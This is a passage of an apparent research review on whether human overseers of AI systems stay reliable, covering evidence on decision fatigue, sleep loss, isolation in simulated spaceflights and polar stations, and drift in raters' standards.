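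Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and came to a different view. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and boards were less likely to grant their requests. Boards also tried to finish all the cases from one prison before they stopped. In their reply, Danziger and colleagues showed that the decline remained after they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was still as large.

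The size of the effect is itself a reason for doubt. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice what psychologists call a large effect. Laboratory estimates for mental depletion, the supposed cause, range from slightly below zero to 0.25 standard deviations after correction for publication bias. If a morning's work impaired experienced judges this much, we might expect to see severe disruption in most workplaces by noon.

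Glöckner then simulated a judge who makes no errors and never tires, but who avoids starting a long case just before lunch. Favourable cases take longer, so they are more likely to wait until after the break. With five minutes left in a session, only 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. The simulation produced a decline in favourable rulings much like the real one, even without fatigue.

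This explanation requires the judge to have some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say judges had no advance details, though the thickness of a file or the sight of a particular lawyer might have been enough. Without such foresight, the simulated decline shrank to about 15%, and it appeared only because the analysis had dropped the last 5% of cases in each session and because the simulated rulings were slightly correlated with one another. The simulation therefore shows that scheduling could have produced most of the pattern, but doesn't prove that it did. Fatigue may still explain some of the decline, but the full fall from 65% to zero is a poor basis for planning an oversight system.

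### Ego depletion

The theory behind the parole study was ego depletion, which the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in the 1990s. It holds that self-control and effortful choice draw on a single limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In a typical experiment, people spend a few minutes resisting an impulse or following an awkward rule, and then the experimenter measures how well they do on an unrelated task that also needs self-control. A popular version of the theory identified the resource with glucose, which would explain why eating might help a judge. The pooled measurements from mentally tiring tasks do not support that version, because people's glucose did not fall.

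The theory of ego depletion has done badly in large replications. In 2016, Hagger and Chatzisarantis coordinated 23 laboratories that ran the same experiment on 2,142 people. The effect was 0.04 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero. Supporters of the theory objected that the first task hadn't been depleting enough. Vohs, who had published influential work on ego depletion, then led a project in which 36 laboratories tested about 3,500 people using procedures that experts in the field helped choose. The effect, published in 2021, was 0.06 standard deviations, which was also not significant.

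These experiments test whether exerting self-control for a few minutes impairs performance over the next few minutes, and it probably doesn't. The experiments are much weaker evidence about an eight-hour day, because a person unaffected by ten minutes of crossing out letters could still reason poorly after six hours of hard cases.

### Nurses and family doctors

Since 2023, researchers have tested decision fatigue on far larger sets of real decisions. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) examined 262,456 appointments with 2,909 Australian doctors. The researchers predicted that as the day went on, doctors would prescribe more of the drugs that patients tend to ask for and fewer of the preventive drugs that take time to explain. With every 15 additional patients, the odds of prescribing an antibiotic rose by 8.7%,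 while the odds fell by 21.9% for statins and 25.0% for osteoporosis drugs. Opioid prescribing showed no significant change, and prescribing of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, did the opposite of what the researchers predicted.

Those results fit decision fatigue reasonably well, but the patients did not come in random order. Someone who wakes up with a sore throat may take whatever afternoon slot is left, while someone who needs a routine cholesterol check may book an early slot weeks ahead. The analysis adjusted for things like age, sex and the day of the week, but not for the reason for the visit.

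Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical helpline, where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of the morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just arrived. Calls went to whoever was free, so both groups dealt with the same mix of patients. The nurses finishing their shift had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and four calls for the new arrivals. The researchers fixed their predictions and analysis before they saw the data, which is unusual in this field.

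The researchers expected tired nurses to rate calls as more urgent, which is the safe option, and to give their own usual rating for that type of complaint more often. Neither happened to any meaningful degree. Nurses who had worked longer rated calls 0.05 standard deviations more urgent, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.10. For every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

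Someone who used time of day to measure fatigue in the same records could mistake differences between callers for decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and to 21.1% at around midnight. People who ring a helpline at midnight are likely to have different problems from those who ring in the morning, and other clinics are closed then.

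*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) found that 45% of quantitative tests reported a significant effect, and that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently. The inconsistent definitions may explain why the wider literature is so divided. If both more prescribing and less prescribing can count as the easy option, a researcher who finds any trend over a day can usually describe it as fatigue.

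The Swedish study is the strongest of these tests, though it has limits that matter for oversight. Software guided the nurses through each call, and they took a lunch break and one or two shorter breaks. Nobody measured how tired they felt or checked whether their ratings were correct. Fatigue could have caused more mistakes in both directions without changing the average rating. The study does rule out a large and predictable slide towards caution or habit within a normal shift, at least for this kind of work.

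### How far rest and sleep restore judgment

On monitoring tasks, half an hour's rest can completely undo the decline, but the evidence about judgment is contradictory. Allan and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, studied about 4,000 calls to a Scottish helpline much like the Swedish one. The odds that a nurse would choose the most cautious option rose by 5.5% with each call after a break, then fell back after the next break. The time since the start of the shift made no significant difference, so a break seemed to reverse the change fully. When Andersson and colleagues compared calls just before and just after breaks, they found no such pattern, and the small differences went the other way. Perhaps the breaks had no effect because judgment hadn't measurably changed before them.

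One night's sleep is not enough to recover fully from several short nights. *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction* (2010) reports an experiment with 159 adults in which participants spent four hours in bed on each of five nights, then had one recovery night of zero to ten hours. The longer they slept that night, the better they did, but some deficits remained even after ten hours.

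Even three nights of recovery sleep may not restore alertness after a week of short sleep. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) reports on 66 volunteers who spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week, followed by three nights of eight hours. The three-hour group improved quickly after the first eight-hour night but then levelled off before fully recovering. In the five-hour and seven-hour groups, reaction times didn't recover at all over the three days. An overseer who sleeps badly throughout a crisis may therefore still react more slowly after a long weekend off than before the crisis. These experiments measured alertness, and nobody has established how quickly careful judgment recovers.

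### Whether people notice their own impairment

In the two-week experiment, people who spent four or six hours a night in bed felt sleepier for the first few days. Their sleepiness ratings then nearly levelled off, while their performance kept getting worse. By the end, they were doing as badly as people who had missed one or two whole nights of sleep, but they described themselves as only slightly sleepy. Van Dongen and colleagues think this is why so many people believe they have adapted to short nights.

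Asking reviewers how tired they feel doesn't help much in finding out whose work has suffered most, because one who feels exhausted may be working better than a colleague who feels alert. *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss* (Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin, 2004) reports on 21 adults who were kept awake for 36 hours on three separate occasions. Those who coped badly the first time usually coped badly again, so vulnerability to sleep loss seems to be a lasting trait. But how sleepy people felt, how well they handled cognitive tasks and how well they sustained attention were largely unrelated.

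People can also overestimate how much fatigue harms their judgment. According to the expert discussions that Maier and colleagues reviewed, health professionals widely regard decision fatigue as a real and important problem in their own work, but the most careful field test found no sign of it. Feeling drained in the afternoon may be a good reason to go home, but it is not by itself evidence that the afternoon's decisions were worse than the morning's.

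An organisation that relies on overseers to say when they are unfit to work will miss some who should stop and send home others who could have continued. A ten-minute reaction test before a shift would detect severe sleep loss more reliably than asking them. But it would be a poor measure of whether they can still judge a difficult case. To test that, the organisation would need to give them difficult cases whose answers it already knows.

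## What do months of isolation and confinement do to judgment?

An employer that feared leaks or outside pressure might house an oversight team together at a closed site for months. Unlike the nurses and doctors in the studies of long shifts, the team's members would not go home after work. They would face isolation (little contact with people outside) and confinement (little room to move about). Nobody has tried this with overseers of AI, so the evidence comes from mock spacecraft, polar stations, real spaceflights, caves and prison cells. Most of it concerns mood, sleep and quick mental tests.

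### Six men in a mock spacecraft for 520 days

Mars-500 simulated a flight to Mars and back inside a building in Moscow. Six male volunteers aged 27 to 38 (three Russians, two western Europeans and one Chinese) lived there from 3 June 2010 to 4 November 2011. They shared 550 cubic metres and worked five days a week on maintenance and experiments. Midway through, three of them explored a mock Martian surface. For most of the mission, their messages to mission control were delayed as long as they would be from deep space.

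In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) followed the crew throughout. Each man wore a wrist sensor that recorded his movements every minute. Once a week, he answered questions about depression, mood, stress, fatigue and conflict, and took a three-minute reaction test in the morning and again in the evening, pressing a button whenever a counter appeared on a screen. The crew completed every reaction test over the 74 weeks.

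On average the crew did well. They slept 7.4 hours a day, reacted quickly and reported little stress. But the men, whom the researchers identify only by letter, differed greatly from one another.

| Crew member | Sleep | Mood, conflict and alertness |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7.9 hours a day, with more and more of it in daytime naps | No depressive symptoms |
| b | Drifted onto a cycle of about 25 hours | No depressive symptoms |
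| c | No change | No sign of distress |
| d | No change | No sign of distress; the most active of the six |
| e | Kept a normal daily cycle | Depressive symptoms in 93% of weeks; 51% of all reported conflicts |
| f | 6.5 hours a day, with worsening insomnia | Highest stress; 34% of reported conflicts; 64% of the crew's lapses on the reaction test |

Only crew member f's alertness suffered, which fits the experiments on short nights. Crew members a and b spent a fifth of the mission sleeping while the others worked, or working while they slept. An oversight team that relies on discussion would lose some of it to such a mismatch, even if everyone were healthy.

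Most of these reactions appeared early and then persisted. Stable differences between the men accounted for 55% of the variation in their self-ratings, so Basner and colleagues suggest that a much shorter trial could identify people who will cope badly.

Some of the differences may reflect how candid the men were. Before the mission, each man took a questionnaire that measures how far people present themselves in a flattering light. Crew member e scored 25 out of 100, the lowest of the six, while a and f scored 81. He may have been the unhappiest man on board or the most honest. The sleep and reaction data don't depend on honesty, and they still show problems in three of the six.

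The crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and eight with each other. At a closed oversight site, the equivalent would be conflict with the managers outside. Overseers who come to see those managers as the problem may stop listening to them.

### Rating unpleasant pictures

A separate experiment on the same crew came closer to testing judgment. In *During the Long Way to Mars*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2014) asked the men on eight occasions to rate 50 photographs, ranging from babies to catastrophes, on a nine-point scale from unpleasant to pleasant. Fifteen photographs were the same every time and 35 were new.

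As the months passed, the men rated the new unpleasant pictures less negatively. On days 366 and 421, the gap between their ratings of pleasant and unpleasant pictures was no longer statistically significant. Five of the six men showed the pattern. Wang and colleagues think the men were shielding themselves from distress, partly because their ratings were least negative when their mood was worst.

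This finding is not secure, but it would be important if it were, because an overseer who gradually came to see harmful outputs as less harmful would be showing judgment drift. No comparison between particular days reached significance, and nobody outside the chamber rated the same pictures on the same schedule. Each session also used different new pictures, so some of the later ones may have been milder. The men saw the same five unpleasant pictures in every session as well, and their ratings of those did not change significantly.

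### Winter in Antarctica

Unlike people in simulators, winter crews at Antarctic stations cannot leave. They often report poor sleep, impaired thinking, low mood and friction with colleagues, a cluster that researchers call winter-over syndrome.

Some think the symptoms get worse after the halfway point and ease as the end approaches. Bechtel and Berning described this "third-quarter phenomenon" in 1991. The usual explanation is that people realise at the midpoint that they still have half the time left to go.

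Mars-500 produced evidence both for and against a third-quarter dip. Wang, one of the six crew members, described in his log two or three cheerful months, a slump that lifted as the Mars landing approached, and then four or five bleak months in which most of the men shut themselves in their cabins. Spirits improved once only two or three months remained. Wang and colleagues conclude that the crew went through something like a third-quarter dip. Hormone levels changed significantly during the mission, but the crew's overall mood scores did not. Basner and colleagues, who had weekly answers from the same men, found no third-quarter effect in any measure. Wang also described more disagreements with people outside towards the end, whereas the weekly reports contain about half as many in the second half of the mission as in the first.

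A stay has a third quarter only for someone who knows when it will end, so the third-quarter dip, even if it is real, would not help predict how people cope with an open-ended posting.

Barkaszi, Takács and colleagues (2016), in *Extreme Environment Effects on Cognitive Functions*, tested the attention of thirteen men at Concordia, a French-Italian station 3,233 metres above sea level, in the winter of 2011. The men had less oxygen than at sea level, and the sun did not rise from early May until about 10 August. Roughly every six weeks they did two tasks. In one, they judged whether a tone was short or long and ignored occasional changes of pitch. In the other, they reported which way the middle arrow in a row of five pointed, though the arrows beside it sometimes pointed the opposite way.

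The men got faster at both tasks, although the researchers had expected the worst results in the third and fourth rounds, in midwinter. Their average response time to an ordinary tone dropped from about 615 milliseconds in the first round to 582 in the sixth, and they were no less accurate. Electrical recordings from the scalp showed no significant change in the signals most closely linked to controlled attention.

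In *Exercise in Isolation*, Abeln, MacDonald-Nethercott and colleagues (2015) tested the same crew that winter with games of memory, matching and arithmetic, and also found no change in performance. Mood got worse in the four men who exercised least and held steady in the four who exercised most. The men chose how much to exercise, so low mood may have led some of them to exercise less.

Only eight of the 13 men who agreed to take part in the exercise study completed it. If the men who stopped were struggling most, the results would look too good. Abeln and colleagues used games because, in their experience, isolated people lose interest in repeating ordinary laboratory tests.

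Earlier Antarctic studies had conflicting results. Barkaszi and colleagues cite one that found worse thinking after three months, one that found no change, and one that found an improvement.

Long isolation may also physically change the brain. Stahn and Kühn (2021), in *Brains in space*, summarise their own work with people who spent 14 months on an Antarctic expedition. Compared with similar people who stayed at home, the expedition members lost about 7% of the volume of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus involved in memory. Those who lost most did worse on spatial tasks and on a test that required suppressing a misleading response. They did not decline on the other tests. Only nine people went on the expedition, so one or two unusual individuals could have produced much of the correlation.

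### How practice can hide a decline

People usually get better at a test when they repeat it, and this makes stable scores hard to interpret. Suppose six rounds of practice would cut someone's response time from 600 milliseconds to 560, while isolation adds 20. They finish at 580:

observed change = practice effect + isolation effect = −40 + 20 = −20 milliseconds

The experiment records an improvement, even though isolation has slowed the person down. A control group that took the same tests at home would have reached 560, which would have shown the loss. The attention study at Concordia had no control group and no tests from before the expedition. Its crew became about 33 milliseconds faster on ordinary tones, but nobody knows how much faster they would have become at home.

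Nasrini, Hermosillo and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Performance During Confinement and Sleep Restriction*, ran into the same difficulty at NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a two-storey mock spacecraft in Houston. Thirty-two people lived there in crews of four, half of them for one week and half for two. Every day they took ten short tests of abilities such as memory, abstract reasoning and recognising emotions. Setting aside the nights when the experimenters kept them up, they got faster on nine of the ten tests, and their accuracy held steady or improved on all of them. They also said they were happy and not bored or lonely.

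Confinement may have kept the HERA crews from improving with practice. Astronauts and mission controllers who repeatedly took the same tests outside the simulator became more accurate on several tests where the crews did not. But the HERA crews used touchscreens and the others used laptops, and Nasrini and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered.

Another remedy is to train people until they stop improving. *Beyond the lab coat*, a paper on research methods in space, cites an experiment in which participants completed 30 practice sessions over eight months before a flight. This removes most of the learning effect, but people who have practiced a task that much may still do it well after their thinking has declined in other areas. Many standard tests may also be too easy for astronauts, who could lose some ability and still get nearly everything right.

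### Long spaceflights and year-long simulations

*Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions* (Dev, Khader and colleagues, 2024) covers 25 astronauts who took the same ten kinds of test as the HERA crews, once before flight, twice on the International Space Station and twice after landing. The researchers subtracted the expected practice gain from each score.

The astronauts showed no general decline, but they slowed down on some tests. A month into the flight, their speed on a working-memory task was about 1.2 standard deviations below the pre-flight average, and it was still that low a month after landing. They also matched symbols to numbers more slowly in orbit. Their accuracy on abstract reasoning, the test most similar to deliberation, did not change significantly.

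The correction for practice was imperfect. It came from university volunteers who repeated the tests at much shorter intervals, and some of the astronauts' scores kept improving even after this correction. Astronauts also live with weightlessness, radiation and heavy workloads, as well as isolation.

One of the tests measures appetite for risk with a cartoon balloon, where each pump increases the reward but may burst the balloon. The astronauts became more cautious as their missions went on, and near the end their risk scores were almost 0.9 standard deviations below the pre-flight average. The HERA crews took more risks over time, with scores rising by about 0.04 standard deviations a session, which would add up to roughly half a standard deviation in two weeks. So isolation does not consistently make people bolder or more timid. No one has shown that caution on this test predicts caution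 about approving an AI system.

Evidence from longer flights comes from individual astronauts. In the NASA Twins Study, one identical twin spent 340 days on the space station while his brother stayed on Earth. According to Dev and colleagues' summary, the accuracy of the flying twin's abstract reasoning fell by more than two standard deviations between the early and late parts of the flight. His largest declines came after landing, affected most of the abilities tested, and lasted up to six months.

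Valery Polyakov fared better during his 437 days on the Russian station Mir. Manzey, Lorenz and Polyakov reported in 1998 that his performance on tests of reasoning, memory and tracking dipped in the first weeks and again after his return, but was otherwise stable for more than a year. Only one of these two men got worse at reasoning during a long flight, so neither case is a safe guide to how a third person would do.

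NASA has also begun simulating year-long stays on Mars. The first crew of four entered a 1,700-square-foot habitat in Houston on 25 June 2023 and stayed for 378 days, NASA announced. A second crew of four completed another 378 days on 31 October 2026, according to *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (Adkison, 2026). *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026) reports that this crew had no windows and no real-time calls with family or friends. NASA does not appear to have published cognitive results from either mission.

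### Being alone

Members of a crew can correct each other and notice when someone starts behaving oddly. A person working alone has neither safeguard, so studies of crews may understate the risks of isolation for a single overseer.

The longest voluntary stays alone have been in caves. The French geologist Michel Siffre spent two months underground in 1962 without a clock. When his team told him on 14 September that the experiment was over, he thought it was 20 August. In one test he tried to count to 120 at one number a second, and it took him about five minutes. He spent six months alone in a Texas cave in 1972 and became so depressed that he considered suicide. The Spanish climber Beatriz Flamini came out of a cave in April 2023 after 500 days, with a break of about a week when equipment failed. She guessed that she had been there for 160 or 170 days.

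Solitude may not be why people in caves lose track of time. In 2021, 15 people spent 40 days together in a French cave without clocks, and they too underestimated their stay, typically by about ten days. The Mars-500 crew lived by the clock, which may be why most of them kept to a normal day. An overseer working alone would presumably have a clock too. The cave stays are therefore better evidence about loneliness and the sense of time than about judgment.

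Sensory-deprivation experiments last days instead of months, but one measured a change in belief. In the early 1950s, Bexton, Heron and Scott at McGill University paid male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small lit room. Translucent goggles blurred their vision and cardboard cuffs dulled their sense of touch. Few lasted more than two or three days. The students had trouble thinking coherently and did worse on test problems, and many hallucinated. Some listened to recorded talks arguing that ghosts and telepathy exist. Their beliefs shifted further than those of students who heard the same talks without being isolated.

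If that result holds more widely, an isolated overseer would be easier to persuade, and an AI system might be the only thing they talked to all day. But participants' expectations probably explain some of what happened in these experiments. In 1964, Orne and Scheibe put people in an ordinary room for four hours, without sensory deprivation. They had some sign a release form and showed them a "panic button", and told the others they were a control group. The people shown the panic button reported more of the classic symptoms of sensory deprivation and did worse on several tests.

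### When people have not chosen it and cannot leave

The McGill students could leave, and so could the men in Mars-500, though none of the Mars-500 crew did. In an earlier Moscow simulation, one participant left on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year party. *Retinal vascular changes and arterial stiffness during 8-month isolation and confinement* reports that one of six crew members left an eight-month mission that began in 2021 after 33 days, because of a health problem that followed an arm injury.

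Being free to leave protects people, but it also makes the results look better, because those who cope badly can leave before the final tests. Where nobody can leave, the people who cope worst stay and keep making decisions. Concordia's crew could not leave in winter either, but they had chosen to go and knew roughly when they would get out.

Prisoners in solitary confinement usually did not choose to be isolated. The United Nations defines solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and its rules forbid more than 15 consecutive days. In 1983 the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian described 14 prisoners in Massachusetts, many of whom reported confusion and trouble with concentration and memory. They were suing over their conditions at the time, which gave them a reason to emphasise the harm.

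A better-controlled study, reported by O'Keefe and colleagues in 2010, found less harm. It followed about 250 men in Colorado prisons for a year, some in solitary confinement and some not. The isolated men did not deteriorate more than the others, though the researchers had expected them to. Critics objected that some of the comparison prisoners had also spent time in isolation, and that the study relied heavily on questionnaires that prisoners may not answer frankly. The result is still hard to reconcile with the view that a year in isolation damages everyone's thinking. It does not show that isolation is harmless, since many of the men were already in distress when the study began.

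The COVID-19 lockdowns imposed a milder isolation on the general public. Ingram, Hand and Maciejewski (2021), in *Social isolation during COVID-19 lockdown impairs cognitive function*, tested 342 adults five times over 13 weeks as restrictions eased. Attention, memory, learning and decision-making mostly improved as people regained social contact. Practice with the tests would also have improved scores, but it doesn't easily explain on its own why the pattern differed between people who had been more and less isolated.

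### From crews to overseers

The samples are tiny. One of the six Mars-500 men had impaired alertness. Even if the six had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. The attention study at Concordia analysed about ten men. With a sample that size, a simple before-and-after comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a decline only if the average decline is about as large as the standard deviation of the individual changes. A smaller decline could easily go undetected and still matter to an organisation that depended on those men.

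The volunteers were also unusually resilient. NASA screened the HERA crews psychologically and chose people who resembled astronauts. Of the 32 volunteers, 26 had at least a master's degree. An AI company could screen its overseers too, but it would need people with the right technical knowledge, and some of them might cope badly with confinement.

The isolation was also incomplete. In later HERA missions of 45 days, crew members spoke regularly to mission control and had weekly private conversations with their families and with a psychologist, according to *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress*. This contact may help crews cope. *Long-term spaceflight composite stress induces depression and cognitive impairment in astronauts* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a 105-day simulation in which people who felt lonelier and more abandoned had more trouble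 switching between tasks. A closed oversight site that cut off calls home to prevent leaks would lose whatever protection those calls give.

The evidence on crews covers about 17 months at most, and the last few months of it come from the six men of Mars-500. The longest group study that tested several mental abilities followed nine people on the 14-month Antarctic expedition, and other such studies stop at about eight months. The evidence on people alone ranges from a few days of sensory deprivation to a year in prison and one caver's 500 days.

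All of the performance tests measured fairly simple abilities, such as reacting to a counter, remembering shapes or completing a pattern. Nobody asked a crew to make the same difficult moral or policy decision in the first month and again in the twelfth. Someone could keep a quick reaction time and a good memory while becoming more suspicious of outsiders or more deferential to the crew's leader, and these tests would not detect the change. To test for it properly, researchers would need to give the same hard cases each month to a confined team and a matched team living at home, repeat some earlier cases, and compare the teams' decisions and reasons.

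## Do people's standards shift when they judge similar cases for years?

Judgment drift, a lasting change in a judge's standard, can affect even a well-rested reviewer. It can't be detected from the approval rate alone, because the cases may have changed too.

### Telling a changed standard from changed cases

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 requests from AI agents each year, some routine and some risky. The table shows the first year and four ways the second year could turn out.

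| | Routine requests (share approved) | Risky requests (share approved) | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 800 (90%) | 200 (20%) | 76% |
| Only the cases change | 900 (90%) | 100 (20%) | 83% |
| Only the standard changes | 800 (95%) | 200 (35%) | 83% |
| Both change | 850 (92%) | 150 (32%) | 83% |
| Both change and cancel out | 700 (94%) | 300 (34%) | 76% |

A manager who sees the rate rise to 83% can't tell which of the three explanations is right. In the last row, the manager sees no change, even though the reviewer now approves a third of the risky requests instead of a fifth.

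The manager can tell the explanations apart by adding old requests to the queue unannounced and comparing the new verdicts with the old ones. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would probably take several hundred old requests, and the reviewer mustn't recognise them.

Exam boards check for drift by having markers rescore last year's answers. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), of the American testing organisation ETS, show in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that the choice of answers can make markers' standards seem to shift when they haven't. In their extreme example, markers award 1 or 2 points so inconsistently that half the answers get each score on the second reading, whatever they got on the first. The markers' standard is the same both times. But if 90 of the 100 chosen answers originally scored 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and the markers seem to have become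 stricter. If 80 of the 100 originally scored 1, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and they seem more lenient.

Real markers are more consistent than that, so the false drift would be smaller. An AI company that rechecked only its old refusals would still make the same mistake, because some of those refusals were hasty and reviewers would overturn them on a second look even if their standards hadn't changed. Donoghue and Sgammato's solution is to compare the new scores with second scores that other markers gave at the time of the original scoring. A company would need to collect second opinions in the first year, before it had reason to suspect drift.

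### When bad cases become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people's standards move when the thing they are looking for becomes less common. In the first experiment, 21 students judged 1,000 dots, one at a time, as blue or not blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue end throughout, while for the others that share began to fall after 200 dots and eventually reached 6%. The second group started to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments hardly changed.

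Warning students that blue dots would become less common didn't prevent the shift. In another experiment, the researchers told some students to judge each colour the same way throughout, and offered some of these students a chance at a $10 bonus for doing so. Compared with students given no instruction, the estimated shift was about a quarter larger among those given only the instruction and about 30% smaller among those also offered the bonus. The shift also appeared when the share of blue dots dropped suddenly, and it reversed when blue dots became more common.

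The same thing happened with faces. As threatening faces became rare, students started to see more neutral ones as threats.

The last experiment most resembled oversight. Eighty-four students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. An overseer whose work has made dangerous requests rare might likewise begin to refuse borderline ones and conclude that the problem is as bad as ever.

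Each experiment took a single session, and the proposals averaged 25 words, so a committee that spends a week on each case may behave differently. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a later paper, also cites findings that the effect depends on social context.

### Range, frequency and feedback

One explanation comes from range-frequency theory, which Allen Parducci proposed in 1965. It holds that people judge a case partly by its position between the most extreme cases they have seen and partly by its rank among all of them:

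J = wR + (1 − w)F

Here J is the judgment, R is the position within the range (from 0 to 1), F is the share of cases that fall below this one, and w is the weight a person gives to range. For a dot whose colour is 45% of the way from the purplest to the bluest, R is 0.45. If the dots are evenly spread, F is also 0.45, so J is 0.45. Someone who calls a dot blue when J is above 0.5 will say this one isn't blue. If 94% of the dots come from the purple half, R stays at 0.45 but F rises to about 0.85. If the person weights R and F equally (w = 0.5), J rises to about 0.65 and they call the same dot blue.

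Levari later argued in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022) that this theory can explain the shift and that range-frequency effects can also remove it. If the theory is right, adding enough clearly bad test cases to restore the original mix should keep an overseer's standard from shifting. But a rival theory, in which people adjust their threshold slightly after every case, fits about as well. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that both theories can predict the size and timing of the shift. People in that study also judged the similarity of colours differently when 90% came from one category, even without being asked to sort them, so the mix seems to affect more than how people use the word "blue".

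Levari's results seem to contradict the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback can determine which of the two patterns occurs. They analysed the judgments of 51 people who each saw two series of 600 dots, one with feedback after every answer and one without. Partway through each series, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. After the drop, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback and fewer with it. Their ability to tell blue dots from non-blue ones, measured as d′, hardly changed.

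Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and compensate by saying it more. They suggest that people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are now false alarms, and become more cautious about saying "blue". In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who started with the feedback series did not widen their definition when the feedback stopped.

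Most overseers get lopsided feedback, because an engineer whose harmless request is refused will probably complain, while an overseer who approves a dangerous request may never find out it was dangerous. We should expect this to make overseers more lenient over time, though none of these experiments tested it.

### Drift among exam markers

Exam markers apply a written standard to thousands of similar cases, and their employers keep records. Studies of marking over a single day conflict. McLaughlin and colleagues found that examiners' scores in a practical exam for trainee doctors rose by 0.88% at each successive station, or 8.8% over the whole exam. Hope and Cameron found that scores in an exam for medical students fell by 3.27% between the first and last groups. Neither study could rule out that the candidates' performance had changed rather than the examiners' standards.

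Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, solved this problem with films of students. Some examiners scored a film early in their session and others scored the same film late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the films averaged 19.9 early and 18.6 late. The performances were identical, so the examiners must have become stricter. However, Yeates and colleagues found no trend across all the scores from the exam, most of which were for live students, so it is doubtful that the films show how far examiners usually drift.

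Markers as a group seem fairly steady over several weeks. Palermo, in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), studied 1,329 people who marked American school tests. Their employer hid benchmark answers, already scored by experts, among the ordinary ones. The markers gave these benchmarks 644,670 scores on a scale from 0 to 2, and were typically off by one point on about one answer in seven. This error rate did not change noticeably over time, although individuals varied from day to day. Performance on the qualifying test predicted accuracy, but experience and education did not.

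Palermo measured the size of the errors and not their direction. A small shift towards leniency would replace some harsh mistakes with generous ones, and the average size of the errors could stay the same.

Measurement Incorporated, the scoring company that employs Palermo, has also looked for changes in leniency and severity over a longer period. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) covers three annual rounds of its tests. Mathematics marking was relatively stable, but markers became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. Overall, the drift changed students' results by less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

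These results suggest that an organisation can keep standards steady if it works hard at it. But markers work under close supervision, with detailed scoring guides and hidden checks, so the results don't show that an unsupervised reviewer's standards would stay steady.

Evidence over longer periods is weak. *Rater severity differences in English language as a second language speaking assessment* found that teachers with four to six years' experience of high-stakes marking were the strictest and those with none were the most lenient. But the study compared different people, so we can't tell whether marking makes people stricter or strict people are more likely to keep doing it.

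### The effect of the previous case

A judge's standard can also shift from one case to the next. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tended to avoid making the same decision twice in a row. Their main explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely.

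In American immigration courts, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. The difference was 3.3 points among less extreme judges hearing similar cases on the same day, and 5.5 points after two grants in a row. In an experiment using real past applications, Indian loan officers whose pay didn't depend on accuracy were 8 points less likely to approve a loan if they had just approved one. With stronger incentives, the effect nearly vanished in the full group. On pitches near the edge of the strike zone, umpires were 3.5 points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one, but the difference was only 0.2 points when the call was obvious. Chen and colleagues also found that the bias was weaker in more experienced judges and loan officers.

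The previous case may instead change how good the next one looks. In earlier experiments, examiners scored a performance lower after seeing a strong one and higher after seeing a weak one. Chen and colleagues could not completely rule out this contrast effect, though Yeates and colleagues looked for it and did not find it.

Unlike drift, sequence effects make judgments sometimes harsher and sometimes more lenient, so they largely cancel out over a year. They are still unfair to the person whose case comes next. They also make drift harder to detect, since a reviewer may reject an old request only because they have just approved three others. Placing the old requests at random points in the queue would help.

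### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

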